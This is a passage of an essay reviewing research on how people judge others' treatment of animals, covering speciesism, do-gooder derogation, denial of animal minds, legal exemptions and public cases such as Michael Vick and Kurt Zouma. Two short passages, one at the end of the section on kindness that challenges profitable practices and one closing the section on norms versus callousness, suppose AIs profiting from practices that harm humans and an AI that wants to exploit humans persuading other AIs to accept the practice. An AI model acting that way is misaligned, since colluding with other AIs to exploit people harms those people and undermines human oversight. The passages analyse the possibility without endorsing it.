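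*The Pipeline Project* (Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues, 2015) reports that people thought Karen's acts were more praiseworthy than Lisa's but that Karen was the worse person. She resembles the man in Kant's *Groundwork* who helps others without feeling much for them. Observers apparently find it hard to believe that a warm-hearted woman could give a mouse cancer, even to save other women's lives. This judgment may be unfair to Karen, since her job required her to do it.

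The same researchers also found that people considered an animal rights activist untrustworthy and bad if he was caught hunting, even when they saw nothing wrong with hunting. In his case, they were reacting mainly to his acting against the views he professed.

In both cases, observers thought worse of someone's character because of an act they didn't condemn. The argument about reputation therefore depends less than it seemed to on the second of its five steps, in which observers count the treatment as wrong. Observers may think worse of someone even for harm they approve of, if they believe only a cold or insincere person would do it. This may be uncommon with ordinary farming or slaughter, because most people don't regard farmers as cold.

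These two findings were among ten that 25 research groups tried to repeat before publication. Six of the ten passed every test the organisers set. One effect was smaller than first reported, another appeared only in the United States, and two findings could not be repeated. That record justifies some confidence in the findings, but each needs checking individually. Karen's case was tested on 3,016 people in 12 replications.

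### Judging people by their views about animals

Observers often know a person's views about animals without having seen how that person treats them. *Speciesism, generalized prejudice and perceptions of prejudiced others* (Everett et al., 2019) examines how people see speciesists, who give an individual less moral weight because of its species. It reports three studies comparing reactions to a person high or low in speciesism with reactions to a person high or low in racism, sexism or homophobia.

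Participants thought worse of the speciesist than of the person low in speciesism, much as they thought worse of the racist, the sexist and the homophobe. They also expected the speciesist to hold other prejudices, and in particular to score higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone approves of some groups ranking above others. So they inferred his attitudes toward people from his attitudes toward animals, and the argument about reputation depends on people doing this.

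According to *Prejudice And Speciesism Becoming More Recognizable*, a summary by the animal advocacy group Faunalytics, participants also thought speciesists would make worse social partners in various roles. Faunalytics goes too far in concluding that humans are clearly aware that mistreating animals is wrong. Most participants probably ate meat, and they may have disliked the speciesist because his opinions sounded harsh, without having any settled view about how people should treat animals.

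It is also unclear how much of the difference came from blaming the speciesist, because he was always compared with someone unusually concerned about animals, and participants may have given that person extra credit. Adding a third person with average opinions would show how much of the gap was blame and how much was praise. The distinction matters because if people gain credit for concern but lose nothing for indifference, reputation would do little to restrain anyone content with an average one.

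### When money is at stake

Nearly all of this evidence consists of ratings, and raters lose nothing by calling a man sadistic on a questionnaire. They might still hire him if he worked for low pay, or play football with him if he were good at it.

In the last of the studies by Everett and colleagues, as Faunalytics describes it, participants played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of their own pay to give another, who has no say. They gave less to speciesists and also to homophobes. This resembles the donation game, except that the recipients' reputations depended on their attitudes to animals.

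This result gives some support to the fourth step, that observers act on what they infer, but it has limits. The participants were responding to opinions rather than to cruelty. Givers in a dictator game also don't risk being cheated by the recipient, so a smaller gift may express dislike without any loss of trust. In a trust game, a smaller transfer could also reflect a fear of being cheated.

Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive in a hypothetical hiring decision that did not involve animals. One candidate wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. When the bonus was cash, people preferred the cheaper candidate. When it was a marble table, they preferred the expensive one, and did so more strongly, on average, if the table was to have the candidate's portrait carved into it. Choosing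 the expensive candidate meant paying about $960,000 more in the first year to avoid a man whose request revealed bad character. If people treat cruelty to animals in the same way, it could keep an otherwise strong candidate from getting a job. But the company was imaginary, and a real board might have found the saving more attractive.

*What Makes Us React to the Abuse of Pets, Protected Animals* (2025) used Spanish-language questionnaires to measure nine things a witness might do to help an abused animal, some involving more personal intervention than others. Willingness to intervene is only a rough guide to how much an abusive owner's reputation will suffer, because a witness who rescues a dog from its owner may not go on to shun him.

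### Observers in other cultures

Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge relying heavily on participants from the United States and other Western countries. This could matter because East Asians tend to give more weight than Westerners to the situation when explaining someone's behavior. An observer who thought mainly about the shock of discovering an affair might conclude less about the cat-beater's character but condemn the beating just as strongly.

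They guess that the difference between cultures is smaller for moral traits, since people everywhere need to know whom they can cooperate with. As preliminary support, they cite an unpublished study in which Americans and Indians drew equally negative conclusions about a chief executive who accepted frivolous perks. The attempts to repeat the ten findings, including the one about Karen, had participants from six countries, one of which was China.

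How people judge executive perks may be a poor guide to how they judge cruelty, however, because cultures differ in their views of animals as well as in how readily they explain conduct by character. Carruthers gives the example of someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the meat, which local observers might see only as ordinary cooking. To find out, researchers would need to show people in such a place both the strangling and an act those people consider cruel, and then ask whom they would trust.

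## How observers judge people who are kind to animals

If people think worse of a man who beats a cat, they might also think better of a man who rescues one. Kindness could then improve a cat owner's reputation, as cruelty could damage it. But ordinary kindness to pets is weak evidence of character, so observers may not give much credit for it.

In most of the relevant experiments, researchers show people someone with an animal, or the same person without it, and compare the responses. These experiments don't involve kindness to the animal.

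### Strangers with dogs

Guéguen and Ciccotti (2008), in *Domestic Dogs as Facilitators in Social Interaction*, ran four experiments in public places, comparing how people responded to someone with a dog and to the same person alone. In the first two, a man and then a woman asked people in the street for money. In the third, a man dropped some coins to see whether anyone would help him pick them up. In the fourth, a man asked young women for their phone numbers. People were more helpful in all four experiments when the dog was there. The women gave the man their number 28.3 per cent of the time when he had a dog and 9.2 per cent of the time when he didn't.

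It would be unwise to rely on these figures until other researchers have repeated the experiment. Critics have questioned the results of Nicolas Guéguen, a French professor of marketing, for years. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports that a journal withdrew five of his papers, citing implausible methods and data among other problems. The dog study was not one of the five, and his university had cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. But Nick Brown, one of the critics, thinks the same problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more". Retraction Watch's *Paper about “sexual intent” of women wearing red retracted* (2022) mentions another retracted paper, based on an experiment very similar to the one with the dog, which claimed that women were more likely to give their phone numbers to men carrying guitar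 cases.

There is separate evidence that dogs make strangers friendlier. Wells (2004), in *The facilitation of social interactions by domestic dogs*, recorded how 1,800 pedestrians reacted to a woman who was alone or had one of five companions: a Labrador puppy, an adult Labrador, an adult Rottweiler, a teddy bear or a potted plant. More people approached and talked to her when she had a Labrador than when she had the Rottweiler, the bear or the plant.

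A Rottweiler needs about as much care as a Labrador, so if people were responding to signs of a caring owner, the breed should have made little difference, unless they thought different sorts of people keep Rottweilers. They more likely wanted to meet the Labrador.

### The same therapist with and without a dog

In 2006 Schneider and Harley showed students videos of psychotherapists introducing themselves. The students found the therapists more trustworthy when they had their dogs with them. But each therapist had made two unscripted recordings, and may have been more relaxed in the one with the dog.

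Braun, Issler and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Do Dogs Really Influence How People Evaluate Psychotherapists?* They filmed a man and a woman once each, reading the same script, and used a green screen to make versions with a dog, with a meditation cushion and a singing bowl, or with nothing added. Each of 481 participants watched one version.

The dog made no difference to how much participants trusted the therapist, how good a relationship they expected or how much they were willing to confide. The sample was large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original. Braun and colleagues suspect that the therapists in the earlier study behaved differently when their dogs were in the room. But they also cite a study by Goldmann and colleagues in which an interviewer brought her own dog and people responded to her no better than when she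 came without it.

The dog in the new videos lay quietly on a blanket while the therapist talked, so participants didn't see anyone being kind to it. A test of kindness would keep the dog in both videos and change what its owner did. For example, the owner could stop to take a thorn out of the dog's paw in one video and look at his phone while it limped in the other.

### Pets and dating

People say they care how others treat animals. Gray, Volsche and colleagues surveyed 1,210 Americans on the dating site Match.com for *The Roles of Pet Dogs and Cats in Human Courtship and Dating* (2015). Women were choosier than men about a potential partner's dealings with pets on 8 of 11 measures. According to a press release on Newswise, 35 per cent of the women and 26 per cent of the men said they had been more attracted to someone because that person owned a pet. The psychologist Hal Herzog adds that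 dog owners were more likely to say it mattered how a date treated their pet.

That last answer is the most relevant to reputation because it concerns behavior rather than pet ownership. But everyone in the survey had mentioned pets in their dating profile, so they probably cared about animals more than most people do. The survey also relied on their own reports of what attracted them, which people often get wrong.

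In the experiment reported in *Dog ownership increases attractiveness and attenuates perceptions of short-term mating strategy* (Tifferet, Kruger and colleagues, 2013), women read stories about a "cad", who was inclined towards short affairs, or a "dad", who was inclined to settle down. Only some of the stories mentioned that the man had a dog. Having a dog made men more attractive as long-term partners, and it made the cad seem less interested in short affairs. The researchers had expected this because they thought a dog would suggest that its owner was caring and able to commit. But a reader who knows only a few facts about an imaginary man may give the dog more weight than she would if she met him.

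Cats don't seem to help men in the same way. For *Not the Cat's Meow?* (2020), Kogan and Volsche photographed two men in their early twenties, both alone and with a cat in their lap. American women aged 18 to 24 saw both pictures of one of the men. Of the 690 who answered about a long-term relationship with the first man, 214 were less willing when the cat was in the picture, 125 were more willing and 351 gave the same answer both times. For the second man, 142 were less willing, 130 were more willing and 383 gave the same answer. The difference between 142 and 130 could easily be due to chance. Women who called themselves dog people were less likely to favour the picture with the cat.

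The women also rated the men on a questionnaire about masculine and feminine traits. The six "feminine" traits are being affectionate, sympathetic, sensitive to others' needs, warm, tender and gentle, so the feminine score effectively measures how kind someone seems. With the cat, the first man's median score rose from 31 to 34 out of 42, and the second man's from 30 to 32. The cat made both men look kinder, but neither became more popular. This suggests that people can form a better opinion of someone's character without treating him any better.

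### Care for animals as an advertisement

In 2010, John Bradshaw and Elizabeth Paul suggested an evolutionary reason for observers to value kindness to animals. They proposed that people who cared for animals signalled that they could also care for mates and allies.

This could work because caring for an animal is hard to fake for long. Someone who took in an orphaned wolf cub would have to feed and protect it for months for little in return. If they lost interest, the cub would die or run away, and the neighbours would notice. Keeping it healthy would show that the person had patience, some skill and food to spare.

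Some of the dating research fits this idea. Gray and colleagues thought dogs might be a better test than cats of a partner's ability to give care, because dogs need more constant attention. Dogs played a larger part in dating on 9 of their 11 measures. But the researchers point out that dogs are also more sociable than cats, which could explain the result just as well. PsyPost describes a study by Zinck and colleagues in which men who wanted long-term partners were more likely than those who wanted short-term ones to show children and pets, especially dogs, in their dating profiles. They may have been advertising their capacity to care. However, a photograph with a dog is weak evidence of that capacity, because it takes little effort to arrange and the dog may belong to a friend.

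Much stronger evidence would come from following people who look after animals well to see whether they become better parents, partners or friends than people of similar health and wealth who don't. If they turn out no better, observers would have gained nothing by preferring them, and evolution would not have favoured the preference. It would also help to know whether people in hunter-gatherer societies choose mates or allies partly for their care of tame animals. We can learn very little from American dating profiles about the conditions in which humans evolved, and the profiles concern partners rather than allies.

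A simpler explanation is that people may care for young animals because they look somewhat like babies. This care would be a side effect of caring for children, not an advertisement. To test this, researchers could check whether people look after animals better when potential partners or allies can see them. The test would not be decisive, because even if caring for animals evolved as an advertisement, people might now do it whether or not anybody is watching.

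### Speaking up for farm animals

Some ways of showing concern for animals, unlike keeping a dog, imply criticism of other people. *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation* (Leach and Dhont, 2023) examined what people think of someone who chooses words that treat animals as individuals with moral standing.

In their first study, 250 British adults read what they believed was a real social media exchange in which a man named John discussed a local farm. In one version he used ordinary words such as "meat", "it" and "food animals". In the other he used "flesh" and "murder", and called an animal "she" and "someone". Readers of the second version thought he was more likely to be vegetarian or vegan (an average of 5.94 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.50; effect size 0.94) and less likely to believe that humans matter more than animals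 (effect size 0.59).

The third study measured how this affected John's popularity. Participants expected to meet him online and read a paragraph in which he introduced himself and described a trip to a farm. They then rated how arrogant he seemed and whether they would like him as a friend, a colleague or company at a meal or a party. The table uses Leach and Dhont's breakdown by participants' diets. In each pair of averages, the first is for ordinary words and the second is for non-speciesist words.

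| Readers | Number | Wanted to know John | Effect size | Found John arrogant | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnivores | 398 | 4.31, 3.00 | −1.04 | 1.77, 4.35 | 1.80 |
| People who eat little meat | 87 | 4.09, 3.24 | −0.65 | 1.78, 4.00 | 1.63 |
| Vegetarians who eat dairy or eggs | 106 | 4.03, 3.12 | −0.69 | 1.71, 4.17 | 1.72 |
| Strict vegetarians | 46 | 3.54, 3.48 | −0.04 | 2.02, 3.56 | 1.13 |
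| Vegans | 148 | 3.08, 4.13 | 0.67 | 2.14, 3.17 | 0.77 |

These effects are large for a change of a few words. Only the vegans were more interested in getting to know John when he used non-speciesist language, and even they thought it made him sound more arrogant. Omnivores rated him as less compassionate when he used it (4.39, compared with 4.84 when he used ordinary words), while vegans rated him as much more compassionate.

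In the second study, Leach and Dhont tested his words separately on people who eat meat. "Murder" and "flesh" made readers less willing to know the speaker, with an effect size of 0.56. Calling an animal "she" or "someone" had no effect (0.01). People may tolerate concern for animals and object only to accusations, or these readers may not have noticed any concern, since "she" and "someone" also didn't make them think the speaker was vegetarian.

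"Murder" is a strong word to use to a stranger, and John might have seemed arrogant whatever he was denouncing. A useful comparison would be a man who used the same word about dogfighting, which few readers take part in. If readers liked that man, the problem with John would be that he was accusing them.

Another study, of students, found that John's language made meat-eaters think him less kind and more judgemental, but not significantly less moral or intelligent. His reputation therefore suffered differently from that of the man who beat his girlfriend's cat. People may trust John but avoid him because they expect him to be tiresome. None of these studies tested whether people would trust him.

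### Do-gooder derogation

Leach and Dhont explain John's unpopularity as do-gooder derogation, which is resentment of people whose conduct implies criticism of others. They take the idea from the psychologists Minson and Monin (2012). Suppose a man who thinks of himself as decent learns that his dinner guest won't eat meat because she believes it is wrong. He assumes that she looks down on him, which threatens his good opinion of himself. If he decides that she is self-righteous, he can dismiss her judgement.

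This can happen even if the guest says nothing. Many people who eat meat also care about animals, and her refusal may be enough to remind them of the conflict.

Research on attitudes to vegetarians and vegans shows the same mixture of respect and dislike. Leach and Dhont cite MacInnis and Hodson's finding that people judge vegetarians and vegans more harshly than many other social groups. In other work Leach and Dhont cite, people associated both groups with arrogance and preachiness but also with care and kindness, and tended to see those who avoid meat as more moral.

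If people resent John because he reproaches them, those who have more to be reproached for should resent him more. The results in the table partly fit this prediction. Vegetarians who eat dairy or eggs reacted almost exactly as meat-eaters did, and they may have felt that his criticism applied to them too, since they also use animal products. If people simply liked others who shared their diet, these vegetarians should have liked John more than meat-eaters did, because most readers assumed he was vegetarian or vegan.

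Vegans, who had the least to feel guilty about, liked John best, though they may also have liked him because they saw him as an ally. They too thought his language was arrogant, so self-defence can't be the whole explanation.

### Putting animals before humans

People might also resent someone who seems to care more about animals than about them. If a man leaves everything to a donkey sanctuary, for example, his nephews may conclude that he did not care about his family.

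Some indirect evidence suggests that people think they ought to put humans first. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* summarises an experiment in which about 200 people repeatedly chose whether to try to feel what a pictured human or a pictured koala was feeling. They chose the koala 33 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, participants did not have to choose between the species. They saw a picture of a koala or a human and chose whether to empathise with it or describe its appearance. They chose empathy about half the time for koalas and about 42 per cent of the time for humans.

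The researchers suggest that people are reluctant to choose an animal over a person because doing so violates social norms. But in the first experiment, people also avoided the koalas when they only had to describe what they saw, choosing them 28 per cent of the time. They may have found human faces easier or more interesting. Nobody in either experiment judged anyone else's choices, so the results can't show that preferring animals damages a person's reputation.

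Putting humans first doesn't always improve a reputation, either, as readers' low opinion of Karen, the cancer researcher, showed.

### Kindness that challenges a profitable practice

People seem to like modest kindness to animals that fits the norms around them, although the evidence is weak and any gain in reputation may be small. There is stronger evidence that people can punish kindness that challenges a practice they benefit from. This comparison is rough because it combines separate experiments. A direct test would have the same people judge a man who adopts a stray dog and a man who asks his colleagues to stop eating pork.

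Observers may dislike both people who care much less about animals than they do and people whose concern for animals makes the observers look bad. That would reconcile this result's apparent conflict with Everett and colleagues' finding that observers think poorly of speciesists. Those speciesists held harsh opinions, whereas the John who said "meat" was only talking as most people do.

If so, reputation encourages people to treat animals about as well as their neighbours do and discourages them from asking for much more. In a village where every farmer keeps hens in small cages, a farmer might lose friends for kicking his hens, but also for telling the others that the cages were cruel. Reputation among AIs could have the same limitation. If most of them profited from some practice that harmed humans, an AI that objected to it might lose standing with the rest.

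## Which animals and which harms count

In most places, the owner of the farm that John denounced as a place of murder would have lost few friends over it. Killing animals for food is an accepted harm, meaning that the observers' own norms permit it, and it accounts for most of the deliberate killing of mammals, birds and fish by people. The acts that can ruin a person's reputation make up a tiny share of what people do to animals.

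### How many animals people kill

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) collects slaughter figures from governments. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) uses them to calculate that about 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, or about 11 for every person alive. Most were chickens, followed by ducks at 4.2 billion.

Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* gives the FAO total for 2022 as 83 billion and notes that this excludes the male chicks that egg producers kill, so the total is likely to be too low. It is also less exact than it looks, because some countries report late or not at all.

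Governments report fish by weight, so estimating the number of fish means dividing each species' tonnage by the typical weight of one fish. Fishcount, a group that does this, estimates that people caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year on average from 2000 to 2019. About half went into fishmeal and oil. Fish farms killed an estimated 124 billion more for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. That is nine times as many as in 1990, according to *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*.

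By comparison, the search of the Massachusetts animal protection society's files found 153 people recorded for intentional physical cruelty. If each of them had killed a hundred animals, the world's slaughterhouses would match their total in under six seconds. Most cruelty goes undiscovered, so the real number of such acts must be far higher, but it could not plausibly be close to the 88 billion animals slaughtered each year.

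### Species and purpose

In two surveys for *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others* (2020), Alexander Bradley and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with killing various animals for various purposes. The table shows some averages from the second survey, in which 355 people rated every combination from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each pair gives the women's average first, then the men's.

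| Animal | Food | Pest control | Medical research | Sport, clothing, trophies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 2.80, 3.68 | 1.80, 2.09 | 2.55, 3.19 | 1.80, 2.38 |
| Chicken | 2.91, 3.81 | 1.77, 2.12 | 2.55, 3.15 | 1.83, 2.46 |
| Dog | 1.39, 1.72 | 1.67, 1.96 | 2.11, 2.57 | 1.54, 1.96 |
| Rat | 1.73, 2.18 | 3.17, 3.55 | 2.82, 3.52 | 1.97, 2.70 |
| Chimpanzee | 1.30, 1.42 | 1.48, 1.69 | 2.17, 2.59 | 1.50, 1.87 |

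People objected much more to killing dogs than pigs for food. But they objected to killing pigs as pests almost as strongly as they objected to killing dogs as pests, so they can't simply have valued pigs' lives less. They mildly approved of killing rats as pests but disapproved of killing them for food. Respondents seem to have accepted killing each species for whatever purpose people around them usually kill it.

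Custom isn't the whole explanation, because people objected less to medical research than to any other use of dogs and chimpanzees, even though few laboratories use either. A serious purpose apparently makes a practice more acceptable even when it is unfamiliar. People judged killing more harshly when the purpose was frivolous, and the average rating for sport, clothing and trophies was below neutral for every species in both surveys.

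The averages are probably lower than a representative sample would give, because three-quarters of the respondents to the second survey were women and the researchers had advertised it on vegan and vegetarian forums. The differences between species are more reliable, because the same people rated all the animals. However, respondents answered questions about the killing and did not rate the person who did it.

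Nozick also discussed a principle he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which permits sacrificing a few animals whenever that produces more good overall, but never permits sacrificing a person. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People*, tested how closely this matches what people think. They told 905 Americans about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless someone infected 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. Each participant read about one species and could answer that infecting the 10 would never be right, however many it saved.

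Of those who read about humans, 65 per cent would not sacrifice some to save more. The figure was 39 per cent for squirrels, 36 for dogs, 34 for pandas, 30 for chimpanzees and 25 for pigs. People were readier to sacrifice animals than humans, but at least a quarter refused for each kind of animal, so Nozick's principle exaggerates a real difference.

An observer who hears that someone has hurt animals will presumably want to know why, and a good reason will excuse more harm to animals than to people. But even a good reason may not excuse everything, since readers approved of what Karen did to her mice and still thought less of her.

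Pets also have a favoured position in ordinary English. Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022), in *Speciesism in everyday language*, used software that processes billions of words and places two words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Words for dogs, cats and horses were closer to words such as "care" and "important" than words for most other animals were. This may be partly because people write a lot about looking after pets, so closeness isn't a pure measure of how much people value them. But children learn the language from the same conversations and books, and may learn the ranking of species too.

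### One person or a hundred dogs

If people learn this ranking, young children should hold it less firmly than adults. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020), in *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults to imagine two sinking boats carrying different numbers of people, dogs or pigs. Participants could save only one boat, or say that they couldn't decide.

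With one human in one boat and one dog in the other, 85 per cent of adults saved the human and 8 per cent saved the dog. Among the children, 35 per cent saved the human, 28 per cent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one human and one pig, 18 per cent of the children and 3 per cent of the adults saved the pig.

When there were a hundred dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. (The abstract reports that "almost all" adults would save one human over a hundred dogs, which overstates this result.)

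The children didn't think dogs and pigs were cleverer or more sensitive than adults thought they were, so a mistake about animals' minds can't explain their answers. In a second experiment, Wilks and her colleagues asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. The difference between children and adults was about the same, so the children weren't just choosing their favourites either.

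Nine-year-olds favoured humans no more than five-year-olds did. Wilks and colleagues therefore suspect that adults' strong preference for humans develops in adolescence, when children learn more about meat production and animal experiments. They tested no adolescents and recruited mainly English speakers from urban areas. Children who grow up on farms might answer like adults much earlier.

Adults seem to put humans first at least partly out of loyalty to their own species, and not only because humans are cleverer. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) ran six experiments with 2,217 participants. Most participants gave priority to humans even when the animals in the story had equal or greater mental abilities. Many also thought that members of other species should put their own kind first.

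These dilemmas are a poor guide to reputation, though. A woman who would let a hundred dogs drown to save one stranger may still refuse to speak to a man who beat one dog for fun. She thinks saving a human life is a good enough reason to let dogs die, and the man had no such reason for the beating.

### The minds of animals people eat

Most people who eat meat also dislike the thought of animals suffering. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can live with this conflict by believing that the animals they eat don't think or feel very much, which would also make it easier to think well of the people who kill them.

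In 2012 Bastian and colleagues showed 66 students pictures of a cow and a lamb. The students read that one of the animals would move to another paddock and spend its time eating grass, and that the other would go to an abattoir and be sold as meat in supermarkets. They then rated each animal's mental capacities, such as fear, joy and planning, and gave lower ratings to the animal bound for the abattoir.

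*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with 959 people who ate meat. It found the same effect, but weaker, with an effect size of 0.30 compared with 0.40 originally. If the differences in ratings follow a bell curve, about 62 per cent of participants gave a lower rating to the animal that was going to be meat. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

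The researchers randomly varied whether the cow or the lamb was described as going to the abattoir, so participants weren't just reporting that some species are less intelligent than others. But everyone saw both descriptions, and some may have guessed the study's purpose.

Jacobs and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of 32 species, from gorillas to houseflies. The more willing people were to eat an animal, the less mind they thought it had (a correlation of −0.45, compared with −0.42 in the original). This could be because people deny the minds of animals they want to eat, or because they avoid eating animals they already believe to be intelligent. Only the experiment with the cow and the lamb shows that being told an animal is food can change what people think of its mind.

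If people deny animals' minds in order to feel better about eating them, those most committed to eating meat should do so most strongly. In *Meating of the Minds*, Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024) had meat-eaters pick a meat dish to cook in the coming week, then reminded them of what happens to farm animals. They conclude from two studies that people who are more committed to meat deny animals' minds more strongly after such a reminder. In the first study, however, the effect of commitment was not statistically significant, so this conclusion needs further support.

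A farmer's reputation depends partly on his neighbours, who are often also his customers. They would have to condemn something they pay for, so they have a motive not to think about it too hard. A vegan neighbour has no such motive, but she may lose friends if she speaks up. Still, denial of mind is too weak an effect to explain by itself why hardly anyone shuns farmers. Nearly four in ten people in the larger experiment would have shown no sign of it, and most of them presumably get on well with farmers too.

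### Exemptions in law

Legislators make much the same distinction. Colorado's law against cruelty to animals, for example, does not affect "accepted animal husbandry practices". A farmer can therefore castrate piglets without pain relief, as many do, while a man who did the same to his dog could face prosecution. Under an exemption like this, farmers help decide what counts as cruelty, because the more of them adopt a painful practice, the more likely the law is to allow it.

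Fish have even less protection. In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 does not apply to anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. Worldwide, 70 to 72 per cent of farmed fish have no legal protection of their welfare at slaughter, and fewer than 1 per cent have any protection designed for fish, according to *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*. According to *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others*, American law on research animals does not count rats, mice and birds as animals, although rats and mice are among the animals laboratories use most.

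These exemptions follow public opinion, but they probably also help to keep it from changing. When someone is prosecuted, the neighbours learn what that person did and that the authorities consider it wrong. Nobody is prosecuted for an exempt practice, so the neighbours don't hear about it this way.

### Dog meat in South Korea

The harms to animals that people accept can change within a lifetime. Dog stew was once an ordinary summer dish in South Korea. In January 2024 the National Assembly voted, with no votes against, to ban breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for meat. Once the ban takes full effect in February 2027, anyone who slaughters a dog for food can go to prison for up to three years.

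Most South Koreans had stopped eating dog meat before their politicians passed a ban. In Gallup Korea surveys, 27 per cent of people said in 2015 that they had eaten it in the past year, compared with 8 per cent in 2022. By then, few voters would have to give anything up because of a ban. They would have had to give up much more to condemn pig farming, and the law does not cover pigs.

The spread of pet dogs was probably one of the main causes. Someone who lives with a dog finds it harder to think of dogs as food. The experiment with the sinking boats offers some support for this. Wilks and her colleagues scored each child from about −15 (always saving the dogs) to 15 (always saving the humans). Children who regularly spent time with a dog averaged −2.26, and the others averaged 2.40. Families who already love dogs are more likely to own one, so living with a dog may not have caused the whole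 difference.

A dog farmer's neighbours may therefore think worse of him now than when he started, even though he has worked the same way for thirty years.

### Broken norms or callousness

The farmer's neighbours might be reacting to the fact that he now breaks a norm. If so, observers punish people for departing from custom, and the amount of harm hardly matters. This would explain why someone can kill thousands of chickens a day and remain respected in their community.

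The alternative is that observers punish callousness, and that customary killing doesn't reveal it, because kind people are about as likely as callous ones to eat pork or work on a pig farm.

The change in South Korea fits either reading. When many families ate dog, neighbours could infer nothing about a man's character from his butchering one. Now that most people think of dogs as companions, they may suspect that anyone who still does it is hard-hearted. They could easily be wrong, since a dog farmer may have debts and no other trade.

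Some of the experiments on how people judge character favour the second reading. Readers thought less of Karen although she broke no norm, and people also thought badly of someone who wanted to hurt somebody but did no harm. Students who considered cat-beating especially rare judged the man no more harshly than other students did, though that evidence is weak.

Bradley's surveys fit the first reading better. People were much more opposed to killing a rat for food than to killing one because it got into the kitchen, though killing it for food doesn't seem more callous. But they were judging acts, whereas participants in the experiments with Karen and the would-be attacker were judging character. Perhaps people mainly go by custom when deciding whether an act is wrong, and by signs of callousness when judging the person who did it.

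To separate the two readings, researchers need cases in which an act breaks the observers' norms without revealing callousness, or the reverse. Most people probably have a norm against enjoying the killing of animals, so a bad opinion of a slaughterman who follows every other rule but plainly enjoys the killing would fit both readings.

A better test would use Carruthers's example of the man who strangles a dog to improve the meat. Researchers could tell half of their British participants that everyone in the man's village does this, and the other half that only he does. Both groups would regard the act as wrong by their own norms. If they punish people for breaking those norms, they should think equally badly of him in both versions. If they judge him by how callous he seems, they should be more lenient when he is only doing what his neighbours do. The participants could then play a trust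 game for real money with partners from each kind of village, to show whether they act on the difference.

If observers care about norms, an AI that wanted to exploit humans could protect its reputation by persuading other AIs to accept the practice, even if they still believed that only a ruthless AI would take part. If observers care about callousness, their acceptance would not protect the AI's reputation unless the practice also became so common that decent AIs were as likely as ruthless ones to take part.

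## What mistreating animals costs people, and whether it restrains them

People who learn that someone has hurt an animal can end his contract, refuse to work with him or avoid his business, as well as think badly of him. Four famous cases, the earliest from 2007, give some idea of how severe these consequences can be and how long they last.

### Four public cases

Michael Vick was among the best-paid players in American football when investigators found a dogfighting operation on land he owned in Virginia. In August 2007 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and admitted a part in killing dogs that fought badly. Nike ended his sponsorship, the National Football League (NFL) suspended him, and a judge sentenced him to 23 months in prison. He filed for bankruptcy while he was there. He played from 2001 to 2006 and from 2009 to 2015, according to On3's *Michael Vick details expectations for Norfolk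 State in 2026*, so he missed two seasons.

By 2011 Nike had signed Vick again and the Philadelphia Eagles had given him a contract worth up to $100 million. Yet in early 2012 *Forbes* magazine, based on a public survey, still ranked him first on its list of America's most disliked athletes. His income evidently recovered faster than people's opinion of him. He later worked in television for Fox for eight years, according to On3's *Michael Vick reveals most humbling moment during Year 1 at Norfolk State*, and he has been head coach at Norfolk State University since December 2024. When his team won its first conference game under him in November 2026, HBCU Gameday's *Michael Vick gets first conference win as Norfolk State completes four-game turnaround* (2026) didn't mention dogs. EssentiallySports' *Congratulations Pour In From Michael Vick's Wife and Others After Norfolk State* mentioned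 a prison sentence but not what it was for.

In 2015, Walter Palmer, a dentist from Minnesota, reportedly paid $54,000 to hunt a lion in Zimbabwe with a bow. He wounded Cecil, a lion who was popular with tourists and tracked by Oxford researchers, and National Geographic (2016) reports that the hunting party shot Cecil again 11 hours later. Palmer received death threats, and protesters forced his practice to close. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will life ever be the same for the dentist who shot Cecil* says it reopened in mid-August without him. He returned in September, about six weeks after the press had named him, and the crowd outside was much smaller by then, according to an Associated Press report quoted in WGBH's *American dentist who killed Cecil the lion returns to work* (2015).

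In February 2022 Kurt Zouma, a French defender for the English football club West Ham United, kicked his cat across the kitchen and slapped it while his brother Yoan filmed him. Yoan sent the video to a woman he was about to meet for a date. DW's *Footballer banned from keeping cats over cruelty* (2022) reports that she told him not to bother coming. Within days of the video becoming public, about 200,000 people had signed a petition for Zouma's prosecution, according to World Soccer Talk's *West Ham fine Zouma for abusing cat, clothing sponsor cuts ties* (2022). Adidas and the French national team dropped him. West Ham fined him two weeks' wages, which CBS Sports' *Kurt Zouma fallout* puts at about $330,000, but the club picked him for a match the day after the video appeared and made him captain eighteen months later.

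Zouma left West Ham when his contract ended in 2025 and has since played for smaller clubs. The cat incident probably had little to do with this, because he was past 30 and had failed a medical in 2024. Peuple Vert's *Un nouveau projet atypique pour cet ancien crack de l'ASSE* explains that he left his Romanian club over unpaid wages. Ilsley's *Former Premier League player Kurt Zouma signs for Dubai club Al Wasl* mentions that several other clubs were interested in him before he chose Al Wasl in February 2026.

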